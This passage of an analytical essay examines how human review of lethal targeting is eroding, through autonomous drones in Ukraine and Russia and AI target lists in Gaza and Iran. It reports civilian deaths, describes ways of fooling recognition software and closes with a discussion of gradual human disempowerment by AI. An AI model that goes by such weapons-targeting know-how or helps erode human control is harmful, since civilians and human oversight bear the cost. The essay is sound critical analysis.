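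A person who "picks the target" may be choosing one truck on a screen, one petrol station or one square of a map, and leaving the rest to the drone.

| Type of drone | What a person chooses | Can a person call it off? | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drone with terminal guidance | One object, often one that software has marked | Until the link drops | Large-scale since 2025 |
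| Ukrainian medium-range strike drone | A grid square, and perhaps the object | Until the link drops | Growing fast; no count of strikes where software chose |
| Ukrainian interceptor | One drone in the air | Until the link drops | Dozens of companies working on guidance |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Probably an area or route | No | Reportedly 30 to 50 a day in May 2025; no later count |
| Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, with an AI module | One site, such as a petrol station | No | Tests since May 2026 |
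| Ukrainian drone tested in Crimea | Not public | No | Tests only |

### A square on the map

Ukraine's "middle strike" drones attack depots, command posts and supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the defence ministry's account of how they work. Before launch, planning software looks for a route through blind spots in Russian radar and air defences. An operator then flies the drone to a chosen grid square, where the onboard computer takes over. Because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable, the computer finds the drone's position by matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land to stored satellite images. It searches the video for military equipment, and when it recognises a target, it puts a tracking marker on it and steers the drone into a dive.

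In that description, a person last chooses the square, and nobody confirms the truck inside it. The ministry may have left out a confirmation step, and a pilot with a working link could presumably watch the video and object. But the software is meant for places where links fail. If the ministry's account is complete, these drones already choose their targets as well as steer themselves.

The size of the square then matters a lot, but the ministry's explanation doesn't give it. One human decision could cover a square one kilometre across, which might hold a single depot that analysts have studied for weeks, or a square five kilometres across, with 25 times the area and perhaps a village in it.

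Terrain navigation is less worrying when a drone does nothing else by itself, because the drone only flies to coordinates somebody has entered, as old cruise missiles did. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes it as a backup on the best medium-range drones of Ukraine's special operations forces. When weather, hills or jamming cut the operator's link, a downward-looking camera compares the ground with a database. American companies pioneered the method decades ago.

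A vehicle flagged by recognition software is more likely to be civilian far behind the front, because a larger share of the vehicles there are civilian. This would be true even if the software's error rates were the same everywhere, for example if it always flagged a hypothetical 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 5 percent of civilian ones.

| Where the drone searches | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
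|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 900 | 100 | 810 | 5 | 99% |
| On a road far in the rear | 100 | 900 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The same software makes one mistake in 163 flags at the front but one in three on a highway in Crimea. A commander who has seen it perform well at the front could easily trust it too much on the highway.

### A box around something the pilot cannot see

At shorter range the change is subtler. A soldier quoted in an October 2026 report by Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service says you may not even see the target, while the AI spots it from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it. His account still includes an operator who looks at the square, although the report's headline translates as "Found – hit. Already without an operator" (Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*).

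LB.ua's *«Спинити розвиток вже неможливо»* (2026) reports a similar shift with the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's venture that the Khartia Brigade flies. The brigade said in March that the drone's AI could distinguish a particular target from a database of them, lock on and guide the drone into it. The drone can fly with or without a pilot, including under jamming. When software also proposes the target, the crew has less to work out than the crew near Borysivka did, and less reason to check the target carefully.

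Engineers tend to describe drone autonomy more modestly. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that existing systems have "task-level autonomy", meaning software can track, help navigate, lock on and steer, each as a separate job. He said that drones able to search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable at scale. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said Russian operators still decided what the target was and that automatic decision-making was missing.

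The soldier and the engineers could be describing the same flight. "Without an operator" describes the seconds after the lock, while "task-level" describes the whole flight, because a person connects one task to the next. But if the pilot accepts a square around something he can't make out, he is relying on the software's identification, even though he formally chose the target. Jack also said that detection becomes much less reliable when a target covers only a few pixels, which may be when the pilot most needs the software's help.

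However, a drone developer for the National Guard, "Walrus", told the same outlet that both sides were already capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely. He expected its use to grow over the following 18 months, or until about autumn 2027.

### Several drones at once

A supervisor has less attention for each drone when overseeing a group, even if each drone needs permission to attack. In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed battlefield reports of Ukrainian drones coordinating with one another in combat for the first time. Deciding when and how to attack is a narrower power than deciding what to attack. For example, a commander could choose a trench, and the drones could determine which of them attacks first.

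Walrus was interested in autonomy partly because one operator could control strikes on several targets at once, but this would also divide the operator's time. A drone that locks on from 500 metres takes about 18 seconds to reach its target. If six drones lock onto different targets at the same time, the operator has about three seconds for each, provided the links hold. There are no public figures on how many Ukrainian attacks use coordinated groups.

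### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a drone that looks like a model aeroplane, came down toward a petrol station in the southern city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. Close to the station, its software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank.

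Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage reached this conclusion. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas. About six flew together, and none sent a radio signal. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of objects it could recognise and attack.

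The missing antenna proves that nobody was steering, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence that this drone chose its own target is its code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account is convincing because its details are consistent with each other, though an independent examination of the code would make it much stronger.

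People chose the petrol station and the software chose to aim at the propane tank there, so the drone was "fully autonomous" only if the tank counts as the target. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the target, which makes it hard to apply when a person chooses the site and a program chooses the point to hit within it. In either case, nobody could call the drone off after launch, even if students were standing at the pumps.

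More human control at the end of the flight might not have saved anyone, because the problem began before takeoff, with the choice of targets. Air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian targets such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. The immediate cause of the crash was that the drone failed to get around a building beside the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), so the software may have recognised the tank correctly.

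### The V2U

Evidence for a Russian drone that chooses targets predates July. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), published in April, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but found enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones flew through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to stay together. They are very probably the drones with coloured wings that a Ukrainian specialist described in May 2025.

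CSIS is right to say "likely", because it drew on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and neither shows what instructions a crew loaded before launch. The assessment is still a real change, since an earlier CSIS study had found no fully autonomous system on the battlefield. CSIS also limits its claim to Russian drones that can work alone at the front, while people or other systems still do the rest of the planning.

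CSIS also says Russia kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties. Four months later, CSIS expert Kateryna Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or deaths that nobody could firmly attribute to the software.

Russia could expand its use of these drones quickly. Civilian engineers and volunteers first developed the Molniya at what CSIS calls the "garage" level. The state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective in combat, and it could do the same with the AI version. Sanctions have not kept the hardware out. American firms made 57 percent of the processors among the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian unmanned systems. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin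 module in a new cruise missile, the S-71M, with markings that date it to March 2025. The module alone isn't enough to establish whether the missile picks targets or only uses the computer to navigate.

### Does any drone now choose and attack alone?

Judging by the V2U and the Molniya, the answer is very probably yes, at least where people have chosen the area or site in advance. This conflicts less than it seems to with the dozen or more people who told Euromaidan Press in spring that such weapons did not exist, because they were mostly asked about a dependable weapon that can do the entire job. CSIS and the investigators in Zaporizhzhia described what drones had done, sometimes badly. The July attack also came after those interviews.

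Ukraine has also experimented with a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Fedorov admires the weapon and had little reason to hide its successes, but he was well placed to know about the tests. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the tests.

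UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that after the 2024 "Terminator mode" trial, people flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers" and a truck that had been hit. This is some corroboration, but it comes from the same source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Nobody saw the attacks, and on an active front something else could have killed the soldiers. If the ten drones hit only these targets, most found nothing or missed, which may help explain why the company did not repeat the trial.

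### Drones that hunt drones

A person can stay involved in terminal guidance, as with the LITAVR, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones. Soldiers use it to chase Russian attack drones such as the Shahed through the air. According to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR*, the software highlights a target, usually from up to 2 kilometres away, and the operator looks at it and presses a button marked "Intercept". The interceptor then flies itself, but the pilot can still control the thrust and set off the warhead.

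The LITAVR reaches 300 kilometres an hour. If it chases a drone flying at 180, it closes the gap at 120 kilometres an hour, so a 2-kilometre gap takes a minute to close. A pilot who notices that he is following a friendly drone therefore has time to stop, provided his link to the LITAVR holds.

F-Drones has fitted the system to every LITAVR since March 2026 without raising the price. Dozens of other Ukrainian companies are developing similar guidance. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet, says interceptors make nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills and succeed up to 95 percent of the time with AI's help.

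Human approval prevents much less harm here than in a ground attack, because the target usually has nobody aboard. The remaining dangers are attacking a crewed aircraft or a friendly drone by mistake, and dropping wreckage on a town. Software could reduce some of these risks, for instance by blocking attacks on anything too large or too fast.

It would be reasonable to allow more autonomy against targets in the air than against targets on the ground, but the two may be difficult to keep apart. The LITAVR's guidance works essentially like an FPV drone's, and manufacturers often treat this kind of guidance as a step toward full autonomy. Engineers who learn how to make an interceptor choose among Shaheds will also know much of what they need to make a drone choose among trucks.

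### Stripes, tyres and friendly troops

Both armies are learning to fool the software. Russian crews have painted vehicles with high-contrast zebra stripes, apparently to break up the outlines that recognition models use. After Ukraine's "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025, in which smuggled drones attacked Russian air bases, Russian crews put tyres and odd coats of paint on their aircraft. Stepanenko says the plane then no longer matches the clean image in the drone's memory. Armies also set out dummy vehicles. Ukraine's ministry says its software can distinguish these from real ones by shape, surface texture and heat, but it has not published a test.

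Attacking a dummy in a field wastes only a drone, but retraining the software can do more harm. To make it recognise tanks with stripes, tyres or nets, developers have to make it accept a wider range of shapes, and if they do this carelessly it will also accept more tractors and lorries. Changes that a human pilot can work out, such as a strangely painted tank, can mislead the software. The Euromaidan Press interviews also give the example of a model trained without images of snow, which may make mistakes when the weather changes.

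Manufacturers' figures are weak evidence of how often a drone will misidentify targets. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, said his model could identify Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In his demonstration, the program showed a percentage over each vehicle, as high as 90 for some of the nearer ones. A score of 90 is the program's confidence in its own label. It can be read as a measure of accuracy only if tests in the conditions where the drone will fly have shown that about 90 percent of labels with that score are correct.

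Soldiers worry that their own side's drones will hit them. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and carriers, and recognition software has already misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons for this reason. Their caution may also protect civilians, because a drone that cannot tell the two armies apart is unlikely to be good at telling soldiers from civilians.

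### What Ukraine's rules require

In September 2026 Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly that the war had to end before AI began making decisions on the battlefield, which he said could happen as early as the next year. OBOZ.UA's *"Нам потрібен мир"* (2026) interpreted this as AI directing combat on its own. That would go well beyond a drone choosing a propane tank as a target, so the Russian tests do not make his forecast outdated. He was also arguing for peace and did not offer to stop Ukraine's own AI development.

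An association of Ukrainian arms makers told RBC-Ukraine that what he described was already happening. It added that in most combat systems the algorithm handles detection and the hardest calculations, while a commander or operator decides whether to fire.

Ukraine does seem to require human review. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. Small Wars Journal describes a stricter rule, under which Ukraine bans AI from the final stage altogether. That can't describe actual practice, because Ukraine has been buying AI for that stage in bulk.

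Even the milder rule is hard to apply to a jammed drone. If verification has to happen in the last seconds, a pilot who has lost the link cannot do it. If his choice at the moment of lock-on is enough, the rule permits ordinary terminal guidance. A medium-range drone that marks its own target inside a grid square would break either version unless somebody confirms the target. The drone in Crimea would too, though the ministry could argue that testing a weapon is different from fielding it.

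The same UNITED24 article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Ukraine therefore has a prohibition but apparently no public procedure for granting exceptions, testing systems or deciding who is responsible for mistakes. Individual commanders may be stricter. One told reporters that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people always make the key decisions, according to Internetua's *Україна провела випробування* (2026).

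International rules are unlikely to require human control soon. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats got a provision on human control over AI in the use of lethal force removed from a UN draft in late September. The United States was also revising its directive on autonomous weapons.

### Can a country under attack afford the limit?

Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible, and told Kramer that this is how Ukraine preserves its soldiers' lives. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and autonomous drones would let crews launch from farther away or stay out of the danger zone entirely. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has predicted that the country must win the race for autonomy by 2027.

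Fedorov goes further, calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and saying the countries that have them will be protected, according to razomua.media. The comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because their use would be catastrophic, and few countries can build them. A module that anyone can buy from a reseller for a few hundred dollars doesn't offer that protection. If anything, its low price means Ukraine's lead could disappear within months.

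Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever it has, and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. He also calls the human-in-the-loop argument "nonsensical", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. That is a good objection to a pilot approving squares he cannot see, but it doesn't show that human choice is worthless everywhere. The team near Borysivka looked at a map, discussed the building and could have turned back before locking on. An army can improve a weak check by giving the operator a clearer picture or fewer drones.

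Others argue that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians than the weapons they replace. Shells and unguided bombs can't detect what they are about to hit, so some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI. A drone that breaks off its attack when it detects a child could be safer than a shell. The Zaporizhzhia drone was trained to pick targets, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it was also trained to break off an attack. To be safer than a shell, a weapon needs a list of things it must avoid and tests showing that it avoids them.

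The law of war also binds a country that is defending itself, whatever its enemy does. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that clarity was needed because the word "autonomous" remains ambiguous. Clearer rules need not restrict Ukraine much where the military case for autonomy is strongest. Ukraine could let interceptors choose among incoming drones, and perhaps allow wider autonomy over stretches of the front that every civilian has left, while still requiring a person to confirm each target on roads and in towns. Even without civilians, the front is a difficult case, because Ukrainian patrols, wounded men and soldiers trying to surrender may be there.

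Small Wars Journal raises two further objections. If both armies field groups of drones that respond to each other at machine speed, fighting could escalate before anyone decides it should, somewhat like a stock market flash crash. And if a drone leaves no video or operator's log, a court cannot easily establish who was responsible. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code because it was unencrypted, but encrypting the code on later drones would be simple.

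## How far war itself explains the loss of review

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza weakened human review in different ways. In Ukraine, machines took over one step of the strike cycle after another between 2022 and 2026. In Gaza, most of the software existed before the war, and officers say the army cut the checks on it within about two weeks.

| Measure | War | Starting point | When it changed | Late 2026 | Evidence |
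|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the machine performs | Ukraine | Sharing positions, suggesting guns | 2022 to 2026 | Also finds targets and steers drones; rarely picks targets alone | Strong, except on drones that pick targets |
| | Gaza | Proposing buildings, ranking people | October 2023 (wider use) | Software proposes, people approve | Strong on roles, weak on extent |
| Time per target | Ukraine | 20 minutes or more from report to firing | From 2022 | 3 to 5 minutes in one battalion; review time unknown | Weak |
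| | Gaza | Discussion of each person, length unknown | About 21 October 2023 | Unknown; 20 seconds for some names in 2023 | One officer for the 20 seconds |
| Evidence the reviewer sees | Ukraine | Often coordinates over the radio | From 2022 | Usually video; sometimes a box around a speck | Good |
| | Gaza | An intelligence file | About 21 October 2023 | Unknown; a name and a voice in some units in 2023 | Several officers; the army disputes it |
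| Latest moment to stop | Ukraine | Impact, if the link held | From 2023 | Loss of the link for guided drones; launch for some Russian ones | Good |
| | Gaza | Release of the bomb | No known change | No known change | Fair |
| Share of strikes | Ukraine | Almost none with AI guidance | 2025 | Growing, no reliable total | Weak |
| | Gaza | Perhaps 13 percent in May 2021 | October 2023 | Unknown | Weak |

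Commanders in Ukraine now see better evidence, but pilots have less time to stop an attack.

If war speeds up delegation, armies would have handed over these steps more slowly in peacetime. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza can't prove this, because no one can observe the same armies at peace during the same years. Researchers can still check whether a wartime pressure acted on the step that changed, and whether review also shrank where that pressure was absent.

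### Five pressures

Jamming is the wartime pressure that most plausibly removed a person from the targeting cycle. A drone's radio link usually fails in the last stretch of flight, so the Russian and Ukrainian armies handed that stretch to automated terminal guidance. Jamming did not force this choice, since both armies first scaled up fibre-optic drones, which it does not affect. It also does not explain Gaza, where aircraft kept their links and human review still shrank.

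In Gaza, demand for targets put pressure on human review. The air force used up much of its prewar list within days, and a limited number of analysts had to supply all its squadrons with targets. Ukrainian troops log thousands of drone strikes a day without the same backlog, because nearly every attack drone has its own pilot, who usually looks at the target. Adding drones there also adds reviewers, but it would not if one operator had to direct six drones at once.

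Both armies were short of skilled people, but Ukraine's shortage was harder to avoid. An FPV pilot can take months to train, and pilots are prime targets. Israel was short of analysts mainly because it had decided to attack so many people, so it could have eased the shortage by attacking fewer people or attacking them later.

Russia and Ukraine copied each other's technology. Ukraine followed Russia in adopting machine vision, and Russia has been developing an equivalent of Ukraine's Delta system. But Ukraine also raced to copy Russia's fibre-optic drones, which are flown by a human pilot, so rivalry spread technology that worked whether or not it kept a person in control. In Gaza, Hamas had no known equivalent of Israel's Lavender, so an army can give up review without a rival to race against.

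A sense of emergency affected both Israel and Ukraine, but targeting errors harmed different people in each war. Armies in an emergency seem readier to accept errors when somebody else suffers them. Israeli leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and loosened the rules within hours of the Hamas attack, and Lavender's errors killed Palestinians. When recognition software in Ukraine confuses the two sides, it can kill a Ukrainian soldier, and many Ukrainians distrust autonomous weapons for that reason. Russia tested its AI-guided Molniya drones on Zaporizhzhia, where the people at risk were Ukrainian civilians.

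### What might have happened anyway

Some delegation would probably have come in peacetime, because armies have a strong reason to use systems that let far fewer people do the same work. Before the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, its army's 18th Airborne Corps was already using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the corps, with 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

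Armies had reason to wait, though, because the software was often inaccurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. So the main attraction was speed, which matters more in wartime.

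The idea that war speeds up delegation is harder to apply to Israel. Its targets directorate, which RUSI says consisted of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, was already more than four years old when the Gaza war began. The air force had run out of targets in earlier wars, so those wars may have led Israel to delegate. The 2023 war then led it to cut review.

### Did AI make the scale possible?

A more political explanation is that Israel's leaders wanted looser rules and the software only carried them out. Several experts take roughly this view in +972 Magazine's April 2024 essay *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but said that human decisions determine how armies use it. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, said AI gives militaries a rationale to be more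 violent and to pursue an agenda they already had.

RUSI similarly infers that most civilian harm from Israel's air strikes was intentional and accounted for. Israel had large stocks of precision bombs with different warheads, and dense surveillance of Gaza, so it could expand or limit the destruction at will. RUSI's inference overrates the accuracy of the army's estimates. The army's model would probably have predicted a handful of civilians in the Malaka family's house, where 52 people were sheltering.

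Ben Daniel agrees that the intent came from people but argues that without AI, Israel could not have killed suspected junior fighters together with their families on such a scale, or given the killing legal approval in its strike rooms. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so officers could approve thousands of strikes individually while nobody judged them as a whole.

Figures from Tal Mimran, a former Israeli government adviser, allow a rough test of this claim. They imply that preparing a target took 60 to 120 officer-days before software sped up the work. At that pace, the 15,000 targets that Israel hit in the first 35 days would have needed 900,000 to 1.8 million officer-days, or about 26,000 to 51,000 officers working full-time. A directorate of 500 people would have produced 146 to 292 targets in that time. Analysts had prepared some of the 15,000 before the war, and fighters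 are easier to find once they start shooting, but these factors are unlikely to close the gap.

Ben Daniel is probably right that long lists of individual targets needed AI. It is less clear that the destruction of Gaza as a whole did. Air forces flattened cities in the Second World War without a list of names, and Netanyahu reportedly told his chief of staff to bring down buildings whether or not there were targets. Ben Daniel writes that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. There is no public count of how many people died in strikes on targets that software had proposed.

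Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the capacity to find targets can matter even if every strike is lawful. The law of war permits an army to attack enemy fighters but does not require it to. Armies have often attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, partly because they could not find more. In his example, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this weakens a restraint central to the law. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an equally hostile war would have been less destructive without the software.

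The two sides of this debate are closer than they seem, because the order to bomb junior fighters in their homes and Lavender's list of those fighters were of little use without each other. But the loss of review came from the order, since officers could have examined each man's file before acting on the same list.

Kahn and colleagues say that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The evidence fits their point about commanders well, but it gives less support to their doubt about the rushed checks, because three officers told The New York Times that some units treated a man's appearance in Lavender as confirmation.

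### Do people defer to the machine?

Even if the army had left the choice to its officers, they might have accepted the lists out of automation bias. Psychologists and political scientists have tested for this bias, with mixed results.

In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for up to ten seconds and identified it as friendly or enemy. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

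Kahn and Horowitz, this time with Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer.

| Result | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
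| Followed wrong advice, as a share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is a better measure of how often people follow bad advice, because the first two include rounds where they couldn't make that mistake. It also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. Both groups were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some people may have just felt sure of their first answer.

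The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5 percent of the time compared with 4.6 percent) when the researchers told them that the adviser had been tested extensively. That is sensible if the testing was good. Israeli officers had a similar assurance, the 90 percent result from Lavender's sample. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors when the software was consistently accurate. Better recognition software in Ukraine could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

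*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also tested Israeli personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 people. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. The experiments found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

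The participants could refuse a recommendation, whereas the army had told the officers who used Lavender not to ask why it marked a man, according to Abraham's sources. This finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the officers' behavior. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with the operator's psychology. One reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also cautioned that people may behave differently when researchers are watching.

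People seem most likely to defer when they can't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight pictures, each for less than a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot disagreed with their answer at random half the time. When it did, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. If they had reversed regardless of whether they were right, it would have fallen to about 46 percent, so they kept some judgement of their own.

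Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave people a much better view. In August and September 2024, 81 Australian trainee officers watched video clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a person approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had AI-style labels, which were sometimes wrong, but the labels made no significant difference to the accuracy of the trainees' decisions. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, which probably helped.

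The Australian trainees were roughly in the position of an FPV pilot with a clear picture. Holbrook's participants were closer to a pilot who sees only a square around a few pixels, or an officer who has only a target's name and voice.

Advice from a human can be as persuasive as advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced an imaginary choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their answer just from being asked again.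 Still, an army cannot assume that replacing software with a human adviser will make a reviewer more independent.

None of these experiments reproduced an operations room in October 2023. Participants' decisions killed no one, and participants did not work for weeks without enough sleep or have superiors shouting for more targets. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes and earned cadets a tiny bonus in their course. Time pressure may matter more over a long shift. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested doctors who read tissue samples and found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

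Most of these tests also leave out anger. According to a reader's summary of the tables in *Black Box Warfare*, posted on Schneier on Security, people who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes. If so, results from a quiet week may poorly predict decisions made in the days after a massacre.

The experiments do make automation bias a less convincing explanation for what happened in Gaza. If reviewers had caught Lavender's 3,700 reported mistakes at the same rate as the cadets caught wrong advice about aircraft, about 300 would have got through. Under a rule to accept every man on the list, nearly all 3,700 would have.

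### A check against the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a partial check on this pattern, though not a fully independent one, because Israel also fought in Gaza.

The number of targets jumped again in the war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers, with the help of Maven, struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, compared with about 430 a day in the first 35 days in Gaza. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability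 to cross-check them was eroding.

On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but its investigators concluded that American forces were to blame. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the mistake to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.

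Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the strike on an Iranian school. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* faulted people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the record. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, says investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. These accounts could all be true, because software can pass on an old mistake quickly, and a person who sees only the same old record will approve it.

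The United States had dropped some of its safeguards months before the war started. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2025. The civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs the war, has shrunk from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

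The pattern therefore resembles Gaza much more than Ukraine. The tools existed before the war, and the number of targets rose sharply once it began. Jamming did not force anyone to weaken the checks. Political leaders had already cut the staff in peacetime, which counts against the idea that war alone explains the loss of review.

The speed did not bring victory either, and nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success. If he is right, careful checking would have harmed the American war effort less than commanders feared.

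### From lost review to lost control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, warns that people could lose control to AI gradually, without any machine seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI becomes able to do more of this, competition pushes institutions to replace people, because institutions that hold back fall behind. They then have less reason to look after people. Changes in one area speed up changes in others until people can no longer reverse them.

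The war between Ukraine and Russia supports the argument about competition, since neither side can easily give up software that gets drones past jamming while the other keeps it. The wars also illustrate why it may matter that states need people to fight, because a soldier can refuse an order but a guided drone that has lost its link will continue unless it is programmed to stop.

Human participation was a weak restraint in Gaza even before anyone removed it. The directors of *NAZA* say that officers who knew families were at home almost never refused. Keeping people in the strike cycle protects civilians only if some of those people will object and their superiors will listen.

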